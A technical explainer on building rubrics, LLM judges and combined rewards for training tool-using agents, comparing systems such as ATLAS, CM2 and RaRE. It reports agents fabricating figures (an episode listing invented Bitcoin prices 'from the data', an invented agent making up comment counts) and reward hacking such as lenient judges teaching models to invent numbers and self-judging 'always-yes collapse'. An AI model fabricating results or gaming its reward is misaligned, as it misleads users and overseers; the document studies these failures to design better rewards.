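The judge's prompt also has to specify which version of the task to use. MCP-Bench tasks come in two versions, a vague one for the agent and a concrete one for reference. For the Steam task, the concrete version specifies the top *trending* game and requires using the game's name as the subreddit. ATLAS's training judge gets only the vague version. The judge that measures the final results also gets the concrete version, with a warning that other readings may be valid. Yi and colleagues' prompt is less consistent. One line tells the judge to take the requirements only from the version the agent saw, and another tells it to evaluate against the concrete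 version. A judge given both instructions might accept the best-seller chart in one episode and reject it in the next. A training reward should use the version the agent saw, because the agent cannot learn to meet requirements it has no way to infer.

The two prompts also treat small flaws differently. In ATLAS's final evaluation, one redundant tool call reduces the score for that portion of the task to zero, even if the agent completed it correctly. Yi and colleagues deduct points in proportion to the flaw. Proportional deduction is better for scoring fulfilment, because a redundant call doesn't harm a user who receives the right five threads. If efficiency matters, it can be a separate criterion.

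### Grounding: trace every claim

To score grounding, the judge looks for the tool output that supports each claim in the final answer. *EVIDENT* (2026) divides this work into three steps for agents that use websites. The judge extracts the visible evidence from the screenshots, matches the claims in the answer to items of evidence, and checks whether each item explicitly supports its claim. If the agent names the right game without having looked it up, the task may count as a success, but the answer fails this test because no evidence supports the claim.

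A claim can also be grounded in the user's request. In another ATLAS episode, a user lists the harvests of ten farms and asks for totals and averages. The agent reports a minimum of 120 tons and a maximum of 200 without calling a tool for either. Both numbers are in the request, so the claims are grounded, but a judge that accepts only tool outputs as evidence would mark them as unsupported.

Computed figures are harder to check because the judge has to verify both the inputs and the arithmetic. The Bitcoin answer gives an average price of 87,900 for the past 24 hours. In the episode as printed, the only price history any tool returned was a single 15-minute entry. The agent nevertheless lists 36 closing prices "from the data". They cover only 35 minutes, and many of them alternate between two values. They also average about 87,630, not the 87,900 the agent reports. A judge that only looks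 for something resembling a calculation would probably pass this figure.

Judges can also easily miss claims that contain no numbers. One of the mistakes Mohammadi planted is an invented promise at the end of an otherwise correct reply to a customer. A judge told to check each step missed most of these promises, although it could read the whole episode. It is therefore safer to have the judge first list the claims in writing, including promises and statements about what the agent has done, and then give a verdict on each.

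### Parameter accuracy: three comparisons

The judge can check a parameter against the tool's schema, the user's request and earlier outputs. The schema specifies which parameters the tool takes, which are required and what values they may have. If the user wants five threads, a limit of three is wrong. If a subreddit name or product code appears in neither the request nor an earlier output, the agent may have invented it.

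Code can do much of the scoring. Mohammadi's rule checker goes through an episode once and keeps a pool of known values, starting with those in the user's request and adding what the tools return. If the agent looks up the policy for a product code that isn't in the pool, the checker flags it. It caught all 50 planted errors of this kind and flagged none of the 100 correct episodes.

Other parameters have no single right value. For example, two differently worded search queries can find the same page. Zhang and colleagues have the checklist writer decide for each parameter whether the value must match exactly or can vary within some tolerance. An agent also doesn't have to pass a parameter that has a default value. If Reddit's tool sorted by "hot" by default, an agent that wanted "hot" posts could correctly leave out the sort parameter, but a literal judge might mark this as an omission.

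### Tool choice: was there a better tool?

A judge can only assess the agent's choice of tool if it knows the alternatives. Yi and colleagues include the list of available tools in their prompt, but ATLAS's scoring prompt has no place for one. In the version of ATLAS where the agent opens one server at a time, the episode lists every available server by name but describes only the tools on the servers the agent opened. If the agent never opened the server with the best tool, the judge has little to compare the agent's choice with.

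Including every tool also gives the grader more to read. MCP-Bench adds ten irrelevant servers to each task, with more than 100 extra tools between them. Names and one-line descriptions would probably be enough for most judgements.

With that list, the judge can take each part of the task, note which tool the agent used, and check whether another tool would clearly have done it better at that point in the episode. The timing matters because an earlier call may have failed. In the farm episode, the agent called a tool for the median and got back "undefined". It then sorted the numbers itself and used the averaging tool on the middle two, which gave the correct median of 152.5. A judge that looked only at the last call would conclude that the agent chose the wrong tool for a median, even though it had recovered well from the failed call.

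The judge should also assess whether the tool was suitable. ATLAS's final evaluation requires the best choice, but with hundreds of tools available, a judge can nearly always think of a better one.

### Which checks code can do

Code should do as many of these checks as it can, because it gives the same answer every time and can read the full logs. In *OpenComputer*, coded checks agreed with human graders more often than an LLM judge did. The table shows a reasonable way to divide the checks.

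| Kind of criterion | Code can check | The judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Task fulfilment | Number of items, required fields, values with a known answer | Whether the answer to an open question is good enough |
| Grounding | Whether a quoted number, name or link is in the right field of a tool output | Paraphrases, conclusions and promises |
| Parameter accuracy | Types, required parameters, allowed values, identifiers from earlier outputs | Search wording, and values for vague requests |
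| Tool choice | Whether the tool exists, whether the call worked, whether a rule forbids it | Whether another tool would have been better |

Wang and colleagues divide the scoring this way in MCP-Bench. Rules check that each tool exists, that the parameters fit the schema, that the call ran and that dependent calls came in the right order. An LLM judge scores the rest.

Mohammadi's eight-rule checker shows the limits of simple rules. It missed all 50 episodes in which the agent used the wrong tool, because the wrong call was valid in itself. It also missed all 50 invented promises, because none of its rules covered the reply. Mohammadi then added a rule requiring a fixed sequence of tools, which caught all 50 wrong-tool episodes but also flagged 27 of 47 real-agent episodes that had broken none of the original rules.

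### Matching against reference calls

Code can check more if somebody has recorded the correct tool calls. *ToolSample* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), from the e-commerce company Shopee, both build on an earlier system called ToolRL and compare the tool names, parameter names and parameter values in the agent's calls with those in the reference calls. Shopee used its version to train a mixture-of-experts model with over a hundred billion parameters, only some of which are used for each token.

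Shopee's formula awards up to 1 point for using the same set of tools as the reference, up to 1 point per reference call for the same parameter names, and 1 point for each parameter value that matches exactly. For names, the score is the number of names in both sets divided by the number in either. The program pairs the agent's calls with the reference calls in whichever way earns the most points, *m*. With *n* reference calls and *k* reference parameters in total, the score for correctness is

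$$R = 6 \cdot \frac{m}{1 + n + k} - 3$$

This runs from −3, when nothing matches, to 3, when everything does. A separate point rewards correct formatting.

Suppose the reference for the Steam task has two calls: one to a chart tool with the chart set to "trending", and one to a Reddit tool with a subreddit, "hot" sorting and a limit of five. With two calls and four parameters, the maximum is 7 points. An agent uses the best-seller chart instead, which happens to have the same game on top. It then requests ten threads and reports the first five. The agent gets 1 point for the tools, 2 for the parameter names and 2 for the values, or 5 out of 7. Its score is 1.29 instead of 3, even though the user gets a good answer.

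The formula can also give too much credit. It counts sets of tool names and takes the best pairing, so extra calls to a tool already in the reference don't lower the score. An agent could call the Reddit tool with several different limits in one turn and get full marks if one of them matched.

Exact matching works better for single steps with known history, which is how Feng and colleagues use it. They split longer episodes into separate steps and keep the preceding conversation, so there is often only one sensible next call. They also found that models learn tool names and parameter names at about the same time, while parameter values are much harder to learn. In an open-ended task with many valid approaches, a reference call is more useful as an example for the judge than as the required answer.

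### Twelve decimals or one yes/no answer

The trainer has to choose how the judge answers the criteria that code can't check. ATLAS and CM2 both use a judge with 30 billion parameters, but their prompts differ in nearly every respect.

| | ATLAS | CM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria in one prompt | All 12 | One |
| Other input | Request and whole episode | Pass condition, examples of failure, a passage from the reference recording, and the conversation |
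| Output | 12 numbers from 0 to 1 | Four short written analyses, then true or false |
| Meaning of the mark | Share of the episode's steps done correctly | Every condition met and no failure found |

ATLAS's prompt divides the scale into four bands: 0.1 to 0.3, 0.4 to 0.6, 0.7 to 0.8, and 0.9 to 1.0. A score in the lowest band means that 10–30% of the steps "were correctly executed according to the rubric". The judge returns a list of scores without reasons, so a 0.7 for grounding doesn't show which claim lowered the score. A program can detect a missing score, but not two scores that the judge has swapped.

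Before giving a verdict, CM2's judge has to restate what the item requires, check that the relevant part of the episode is there, test the pass condition, and go through each example of failure. A person can read these steps afterwards and find any mistake.

Zhang and colleagues argue that yes/no answers are also more consistent. Deciding whether a condition holds is easier than placing an episode on a scale, and a judge whose scores vary between 0.6 and 0.7 adds random differences that GRPO can magnify. But a yes/no answer doesn't record partial success, so an agent that gets four of five threads right receives the same mark as one that gets none right. The rubric writer can fix this by splitting the criterion into five, one for each thread. Code then counts the successes, so the judge doesn't have to give a fractional score.

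The case for putting all the criteria in one prompt is cost. ATLAS trains on 16 tasks at a time with four episodes each, which makes 64 judge calls per batch. One call per criterion would take 768, and each would include the whole episode again, typically around 11,000 tokens. Serving software can often reuse its work when many prompts begin with the same text, so it helps to put the episode first and the criterion last. CM2's prompt has them the other way round. (Its main text also describes a single call that returns a verdict on every item, although the printed prompt has room for only one.)

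A compromise is to have the judge score a few related criteria per call, giving a quotation from the episode and a yes/no verdict for each. Order may still affect the scores. Wang and colleagues shuffle their judge prompt and average the scores to make them more stable. Neither ATLAS nor CM2 compares the two formats on the same episodes, so the case for yes/no rests mainly on the argument about noise and on how easy the verdicts are to check.

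ATLAS defines a score as the share of correct steps, which is a more serious problem than its use of decimals. The definition works for a criterion such as "uses suitable tools", where most steps count, but works badly for one about the final answer, which is a single step. Taken literally, it gives a wrong answer a higher score when the episode is longer. An agent that makes two correct calls and then writes a false answer scores 0.67, because two of its three steps are correct, while one that makes 19 correct calls before the same false answer scores 0.95. A judge may well ignore the definition and use common sense, but then nobody knows what its scores measure.

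### One episode, scored on all 12 criteria

The following episode is invented, but it uses the Steam rubric from the previous section. The agent does three things:

1. It calls a Steam chart tool for trending games. The tool returns a ranked list with a time and a source link. The top game is called Northwake.
2. It calls a Reddit tool for the subreddit "Northwake", with "hot" sorting and a limit of five. The tool returns five titles with links, but comment counts for only the first three: 412, 268 and 151.
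3. It writes the answer. It lists all five threads with links and gives the counts as 412, 268, 151, 97 and 64. It also gives the retrieval time in UTC, warns that the figures change quickly, explains why it used the trending chart, and notes that none of the threads is a pinned post.

The last two counts are inventions. They look plausible because they continue the downward trend.

| No. | Criterion | Weight | Evidence | Yes/no | Graded |
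|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensible chart, exact title | 10 | Northwake is first in the returned list, and the answer explains the chart | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Current data | 10 | Two fresh calls, time in UTC, warning about changes | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Right subreddit | 9 | The subreddit has the game's exact name | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Five "hot" threads | 9 | Five different threads, with a note on pinned posts | 1 | 1 |
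| 5 | Exact thread details | 8 | Two comment counts are not in the tool output | **0** | **0.6** |
| 6 | Suitable Steam source | 7 | Dedicated chart tool | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | Suitable Reddit tool | 8 | Tool sorts by "hot" and stops at five | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | Search if the names differ | 8 | The names match, so no search is necessary | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | Claims match tool outputs | 6 | The counts 97 and 64 have no source | **0** | **0.6** |
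| 10 | Same game in both steps | 7 | The Reddit call uses the name from Steam | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | Reddit parameters | 5 | Right subreddit, sorting, limit and comment field | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | Steam parameters | 6 | Returns the trending leader, and the answer names the chart | 1 | 1 |

Criterion 8 counts as met here, so that the agent loses nothing for skipping a pointless search.

The episode fails two criteria, the ones on exact thread details and grounded claims. A graded judge could reasonably give each of them 0.6, because three of the five counts are right. But other ways of counting are just as reasonable. The game, the subreddit, five titles and five counts make 12 claims, of which 10 have support, so grounding would get 0.83. With the links included, 14 of the 16 details in criterion 5 are correct, so it would get 0.88. By the share of steps, either criterion would get 0.67, which falls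 between two of ATLAS's bands. The same judge might count differently each time it scores this episode.

The user asked for real numbers and "not just guesses", which favours the yes/no mark. One invented count makes the other four less useful, since the user can't tell which are real. Suppose another agent gets the same tool output, reports the three counts it has, and says the other two are missing. On a yes/no scale it still fails criterion 5, but it passes criterion 9, so it scores a full point higher on grounding than the answer with invented counts. On the graded scale the gap is 0.4, or only 0.17 if the judge counts all 12 claims.

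If the Reddit server has a tool that fetches a single thread, both agents should have used it to get the missing counts. None of the rubric's three criteria on tool choice covers this.

A program could have confirmed both failures without a judge. It would compare each count in the answer with the count for the same thread in the raw Reddit output, and it would find no count there for the fourth and fifth threads. This check works only on the complete output. If the logging code had cut off the response before the last two counts, the record would look the same, and a judge working from it should answer that it cannot tell.

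## Choosing and testing the judge

A language model marks whatever code can't check, and those marks determine the rest of the reward. The judge can be anything from a model small enough to run beside the training process to one of the most expensive commercial models. A model's size and reputation are poor guides to how well it marks against a particular rubric, so it is worth testing a judge before using it in training.

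### A test before training

The test compares the candidate's marks with more trustworthy marks on the same episodes.

1. Run the starting model on about 50 training tasks, with four episodes per task. Episodes from a stronger model are a poor substitute because they contain different mistakes.
2. Get reference marks for every criterion, either from people who know the subject or from a panel of stronger models made by different companies.
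3. Have the candidate judge mark the same episodes, using the prompt that training will use.
4. Count how often the two agree, how often the judge gives false credit (it marks a criterion as met and the reference does not), and how often it misses credit (the reverse).
5. For each pair of episodes of the same task, check whether the judge and the reference prefer the same one.

With 12 criteria per task, this gives 2,400 marks and 300 pairs. The pairs matter because GRPO compares only episodes of the same task. The test needs repeating during training because the model's mistakes change as it learns.

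For some criteria, a program can supply the reference marks. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested two of OpenAI's open-weight models as judges on instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three bullet points. GPT-OSS-20B recognised 87% of the requirements that a response met and rejected 72% of those it failed. The larger GPT-OSS-120B did no better, with 86% and 71%. Both therefore gave credit for more than a quarter of the failed requirements. For agent episodes, planted mistakes like Mohammadi's provide reference marks.

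### Scale AI's comparison of judges

The most detailed published test of this kind comes from Scale AI. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a seven-billion-parameter model answer 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts from their training set. The reference for each criterion was the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Figures are percentages of all marks, so each judge's three figures for a field add up to 100, apart from rounding.

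| Judge | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | False credit, medical | False credit, science | Missed credit, medical | Missed credit, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0 | 90.4 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 84.8 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
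| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Model size explains little of this. GPT-OSS-20B has fewer parameters than Qwen3-30B-A3B but agrees with the panel far more often. Judging errors also vary by field, and GPT-4o-mini gives almost twice as much false credit in science as in medicine.

An agreement rate can be misleading if we don't know what share of the criteria the responses meet. In a related analysis, the untrained model met roughly 30% of the criteria, counted by weight. If the same share applies here, a judge that answered "no" to everything would agree with the panel about 70% of the time, more often than Qwen3-30B-A3B did. Qwen3-30B-A3B gave false credit on 37.1% of all criteria, which would then be more than half of the criteria the responses failed.

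The panel stands in for human judges, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and science experts on about 3,200 marks in each field. They used macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives passes and failures equal weight. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B was about as close to the experts as the panel members were. The experts marked older models' answers against different rubrics, so these scores are better evidence of the panel's general competence than of the accuracy of its marks in the table.

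Comparing the judge with experts also helps decide whether to put all the criteria in one prompt. In medicine, marking each criterion in a separate call changed agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points. This weakens the case for making 12 calls per episode, at least when the text is short.

The judge that scored higher on the test also gave better training results. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the model's HealthBench score rose to about 0.32 and stayed there. With GPT-4o-mini, it peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, as the model learned to earn more false credit. Each setting had only one training run.

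All of this concerns written answers of at most 2,000 tokens, without tool calls. A judge grading an agent has to find evidence in a record several times as long, and nobody has published a comparable table for agent episodes.

### Why did a small judge do well in ATLAS?

*Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* seems to contradict the bottom row of that table. Its ATLAS agents trained on rubric scores from Qwen3-30B fulfilled tasks better than those trained on GPT-4o's scores (3.87 versus 3.43 out of 10 in the clearest case). The paper concludes that small models can be effective judges if they have a task-level rubric. Gunjal and colleagues had also reported that rubrics help smaller judges match human preferences.

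The two results don't directly conflict, because Scale AI tested GPT-4o-mini, not GPT-4o. It is still odd that a judge from a model family that gives so much false credit trains agents well.

One possible explanation is that leniency cancels out. Suppose an episode truly meets a share *t* of its equally weighted criteria. The judge wrongly passes a share *f* of the unmet criteria and wrongly fails a share *m* of the met ones, at random. The average score is then

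$$E[\text{score}] = (1-m)\,t + f\,(1-t) = f + (1 - f - m)\,t$$

The constant *f* is the same for every episode in the group, so GRPO subtracts it out. The factor (1 − *f* − *m*) shrinks the gaps between episodes, but as long as it stays positive, better episodes still score higher on average. With the medical figures and the 30% assumption, the factor is about 0.44 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.82 for GPT-OSS-120B. A true gap of 0.25 between two episodes therefore becomes 0.11 with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge and 0.21 with GPT-OSS-120B. Random errors can hide the smaller gap more easily.

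However, this works only if the judge is equally lenient to all episodes. In the Steam task from the previous section, one agent invented the last two comment counts and the other reported them as missing. A correct judge gives the honest answer 85 of the 93 weight points and the invented one 79. A careless judge might see five numbers in the invented answer and pass it on every criterion, while still failing the honest answer for its gaps. The invented answer then scores 93 and the honest one 85, so GRPO trains the agent to make up numbers.

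The evidence doesn't show which kind of leniency ATLAS had. ATLAS doesn't report how often the judge ranked episodes correctly within a group, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Their GPT-4o-mini run suggests that a judge's errors don't simply cancel out, since a judge that gave much less false credit still misdirected the model's training.

Three other differences are just as hard to rule out:

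- **Model version.** ATLAS used the release called Instruct-2507. Scale AI's table lists only Qwen3-30B-A3B, which may be an earlier release.
- **Subject.** Many agent criteria ask the judge to match an answer against tool outputs, which may suit a small model better than marking medical explanations.
- **Score format.** Scale AI's judges explained each verdict and answered yes or no. ATLAS's judge returned decimals without reasons. A model that says yes too readily might still give weak episodes 0.6 and good ones 0.9.

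ATLAS's results support chance more than any other explanation. The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars, and training used groups of only four episodes. Agents trained with Qwen3-30B's scores did better on task fulfilment in three of four comparisons (two agents on two test sets) and worse in the fourth. On grounding, tool choice and parameter accuracy, agents trained with GPT-4o's scores did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, though often by little. The same outside judge, o4-mini, scored all of these agents. The two training judges seem to have been about equally good, which is useful to know if one is much cheaper.

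Better criteria also reduce the need for a strong judge. Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, with three sets of checklists and two judges. They tested the resulting models on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check.

| Source of the checklists | GPT-OSS-20B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge | Gain from the larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
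| The starting model | 75.07 | 80.97 | 5.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model | 82.41 | 84.00 | 1.59 |
| The true constraints in the data | 85.90 | 86.58 | 0.68 |

The starting model scored 73.89. The larger judge led to scores almost six points higher than the smaller one when the checklists were poor, but less than one point higher when they were exact. This makes ATLAS's claim about small judges plausible, although the Steam rubric isn't easy to apply because its demands are bundled and overlapping.

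### Two judges instead of one

Another approach is to train with two judges and use their disagreement. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, call their version RaRE. Each judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one overall rating from 1 to 5, without marking each criterion separately. RaRE then takes a simple average of the two ratings and makes two changes to it.

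It first weights each judge by its confidence. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a judge about to write "4" may also have given "5" a high probability. From these probabilities RaRE computes an expected rating *E* and a variance, and weights the judge by

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \text{variance}}$$

Suppose judge A gives equal probability to ratings of 4 and 5. Its expected rating is 4.5, its variance is 0.25 and its weight is 0.8. Judge B gives equal probability to 1 and 5, so its expected rating is 3, its variance is 4 and its weight is 0.2. The simple average of the two expected ratings is 3.75, but the weighted average is 4.2, which is closer to judge A's rating because judge A has the lower variance.

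RaRE also ignores responses on which the judges disagree too much. In medicine the limit was 30% of the scale's range, or 1.2 points. Here the ratings differ by 1.5, so RaRE replaces the response's reward with the average reward of the group's remaining responses. This makes the response's advantage zero, so it doesn't affect the update.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, on Gunjal and colleagues' medical and science prompts. These are the HealthBench results:

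| Training judge or judges | Score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.257 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.296 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, simple average | 0.307 |
| The same, ignoring disagreements | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| The same, ignoring disagreements | **0.364** |

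Averaging alone didn't beat the better of the two judges. Ignoring disagreements seems to account for most of the gain, and the full method did best. GPT-4o-mini also graded this benchmark, which could favour models trained with it as a judge. When GLM-5.3-Flash, from a different company, regraded the answers, RaRE still scored highest, at 0.355. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge dropped from 0.339 to 0.308.

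That drop also casts doubt on GPT-4o-mini's lead over GPT-OSS-120B, which reverses Scale AI's ranking. Liu and colleagues give no regraded score for the GPT-OSS-120B model. That model learned to write excessively long answers, and in a shorter version of the benchmark, 97% of its answers reached the length limit.

RaRE's own gain is less certain than it looks in the table. With the Gemini and DeepSeek pair, ignoring 5% of responses raised the score on a 1,000-prompt subset from 0.314 to 0.330, while ignoring only 2% lowered it to 0.273. Leaving out so few responses seems unlikely to do that much damage, and ordinary variation between training runs seems a more likely cause. If runs vary that much, RaRE's lead of 0.025 over the best single judge could be luck. The confidence intervals on HealthBench can't rule this out, because they reflect the choice of prompts and not repeated training.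 On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Liu and colleagues did train five times per setting. RaRE scored 0.412 against 0.406 for the best single judge, which was not a significant difference.

Disagreements between judges can show which one is more lenient. In later runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.61% of the responses that RaRE ignored. In one case, the rubric required a clear statement that doctors should not override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The response argued the opposite, but GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96.

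Here the stricter judge was right, so ignoring the response discarded a correct judgment. For an agent that invents comment counts, the same rule would remove a deserved penalty whenever one of the two judges missed the invention. If disagreements are rare, it seems better to send them to a stronger judge, or to a program if a program can check the claim. Nobody has tested this variant against RaRE.

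### A model as its own judge

The easiest judge to set up is the model being trained, because it is already loaded on the machines. Dash and colleagues tried this with Command R7B, using the same weights to write and grade the responses. The model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, while the reward it gave itself rose. They call this "always-yes collapse" because the judge ends up passing nearly every item.

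They give two reasons for it. First, when the model judges, it tends to overlook the same faults it makes when writing. Second, because both jobs use the same weights, an update can raise the reward either by improving the responses or by making the judge more lenient, and nothing in the training objective favours improving the responses.

Another of their experiments helps separate these causes. They used a frozen copy of the starting model as judge, so training could not make the judge more lenient. After 200 steps the score was 73.83, almost the same as at the start. Freezing the judge seems to prevent the collapse, but a judge no better than the writer did not help the writer improve.

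Their remedy for the shared model has three parts:

- The model marks each item several times, and the reward uses the combined vote.
- It also trains as a judge, on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses where the votes were clear.
- A penalty lowers the rate of "yes" votes on responses that failed the checklist as a whole.

With three votes, known labels and a strong penalty, the IFEval score reached 74.77 after 100 steps. Weakening the penalty raised it to 75.56, adding the model's recent responses raised it to 76.27, and using eight votes instead of three raised it to 77.02. That is a gain of about three points, compared with more than eight with GPT-OSS-20B as judge, though that run lasted 200 steps. The collapse took up to 400 steps to reach its low point, so 100 steps are too few to tell whether the remedy lasts. The remedy also requires correctly labelled examples,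 which many agent tasks lack.

A separate judge from the same model family is a milder case. ATLAS's agents and its small judge are all Qwen models, so they may share some blind spots, but the judge stayed fixed and so could not drift as Command R7B did.

### When strong judges share a preference

A panel of strong models can't reveal a bias that all its members share. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that Meta's AI researchers found such a bias in September 2026. They removed a section, such as the introduction, from published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. The judges, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, preferred the replacement to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

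Using a rubric made this worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote criteria for each task in the standard way, the model's text outscored the expert's every time. According to Meta, this happened because the criteria rewarded breadth and penalised authors for what they had deliberately left out. A judge can mark each of these criteria correctly and still prefer the worse text, so measuring agreement on each criterion would not reveal the problem.

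To fix this, Meta revised the instructions for writing rubrics until expert passages scored higher. On held-out papers, the model's passages initially outscored the experts' by an average of 4.2 points, but after seven rounds of revision the experts' led by 2.76. Researchers then preferred the writer trained on the new rubrics to the untrained one in 16 of 18 blind comparisons based on their own papers. The method helped much less on Wikipedia articles, where it raised the score from 2.7 to 4.0 on a scale that gives human writing 10. The approach also assumes that the published section is better than the replacement. The 38 human judgements that Novaknown reports don't test this assumption, because they compare the trained writer with the untrained one.

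For agents, the equivalent check is to have an expert do a few of the tasks with the same tools and see whether the judge scores the expert's episodes above the model's. An expert doing the Steam task would probably leave out the time zone and the defence of the chosen chart, and would lose marks for this under GPT-5's rubric. That would suggest a fault in the rubric, which changing the judge couldn't fix.

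### What judging costs

Liu and colleagues report the fees for judging 6,400 responses, the number in one full training run. RaRE's two judges cost $4.46 in total, $0.99 for GPT-4o-mini and $3.47 for DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-4o alone cost $18.42, and the model trained with it scored lower on HealthBench (0.335) than the one trained with RaRE (0.364). Adding the second judge roughly doubled the typical wait for each batch of rewards, from 1.01 to 2.06 seconds, because the code called the judges one after the other.

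These sums are small because responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, while ATLAS's episodes often run to about 11,000. If fees rose tenfold with length, the same number of episodes would cost about $10 with GPT-4o-mini and $184 with GPT-4o. A separate call for each of 12 criteria could raise those totals to about $120 and $2,200, before any discount for repeated text. The ATLAS paper says judging long episodes with frontier models often dominates the cost of training, but it gives no figures.

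The compute a judge needs depends on how long it reasons as well as how many parameters it has. Dash and colleagues let their judges reason for up to 32,000 tokens before answering, and a small model that does this for every item can use more compute than a large one that answers immediately. Liu and colleagues ran their judges with little or no reasoning.

The trainer pays for a rubric once per task but for a judge on every episode. Dash and colleagues gained 3.5 points by replacing DeepSeek-R1's checklists with exact ones and keeping the small judge, and 1.6 points by keeping DeepSeek-R1's checklists and switching to the large judge. Exact constraints are rarely available for agent tasks, but the comparison suggests spending on the rubric first. A sensible order is to fix the rubric, run the test on several cheap judges, and pay for a stronger one only if they rank episodes of the same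 task badly.

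## Combining the scores into one reward

The judge and the coded checks produce a list of marks for each episode, but GRPO needs one number. The formula that combines the marks determines how much each failure lowers the reward and whether good work elsewhere can make up for it, so different formulas can rank the same episodes differently.

Four invented attempts at the Steam task show this. As in the earlier scoring example, the Reddit tool returns five thread titles but comment counts for only three. The judge answers yes or no for each of the 12 criteria.

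| Episode | What the agent reports | Criteria failed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Five threads, with two counts marked as unavailable | 5 |
| B | Only the three threads that have counts | 4, 5 |
| C | Five threads, with two invented counts | 5, 9 |
| D | Only the name of the game | 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 11 |

A user who asked for real numbers would want A most and would probably prefer B to C.

### Two kinds of average

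The plain weighted average divides the weight of the criteria met by the total weight, which is 93 for this rubric. It gives A 0.914, C 0.849, B 0.817 and D 0.419. C, the answer with invented content, scores higher than B, the short honest answer, because listing five threads has a weight of 9 and matching the tool outputs has a weight of only 6.

ATLAS takes the average in two stages. For each category *R* (fulfilment, tool choice, grounding or parameters), it computes a weighted average of the judge's scores *d*ᵢ. It then adds up the categories with fixed weights *α*:

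$$S_R = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} W_i\, d_i}{\sum_{i \in R} W_i}, \qquad r = \sum_R \alpha_R\, S_R$$

*Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* gives no figures for the category weights but states that task fulfilment has the highest. The calculations here assume a weight of 0.4 for fulfilment and 0.2 for each of the others. Episode A earns 38/46 of the fulfilment score and full marks in the other categories, so its combined score is 0.4 × 0.826 + 0.6 = 0.930. B scores 0.852, C 0.838 and D 0.436. B now scores higher than C, but only by 0.014.

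The two-stage average stops a category from gaining influence just because it has more criteria. The two grounding criteria make up 14% of the plain average but 20% of the two-stage average. However, the two-stage average also distorts the weights that GPT-5 chose. Under the assumed category weights, the criterion on Reddit parameters contributes slightly more to the reward (0.091) than naming the right game (0.087), even though their weights are 5 and 10. These effective weights are worth calculating before training.

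*RUBAS* also uses two stages, with category weights from 0 to 3 that depend on the type of task. A category that doesn't apply gets a weight of 0.

### Negative criteria

Some criteria describe things the agent should not do. In the formula that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives for the standard weighted sum, these criteria have negative weights, and *s*ᵢ is 1 if the unwanted behaviour occurs:

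$$r = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}\right)$$

The denominator includes only the positive weights, so a perfect episode earns 1. Clipping raises negative totals to 0.

Gunjal and colleagues instead word such criteria positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and reward the model for meeting them. They give these pitfall criteria a weight of 0.9, compared with 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones.

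Under GRPO, the two approaches are nearly equivalent. Before clipping, their rewards differ only by a constant and a scale factor, which GRPO's normalisation removes. With clipping, further violations don't lower the reward once the total reaches zero, so an agent that reached zero by leaking a customer's address loses no more reward by leaking the phone number too.

### Easy points can replace important ones

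In a weighted sum, the points for a criterion don't depend on how hard it is to meet, so an agent can skip a difficult decision and make up the lost points with easy additions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested for this before any training by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Paraphrasing alone changed the reward by about one point.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | Rewritten groups with failure clauses |
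|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Under the weighted sum, removing the most important advice lowered the reward no more than paraphrasing did, while mentioning one more item raised it substantially. Reward designers can run this test on their own formulas with little effort.

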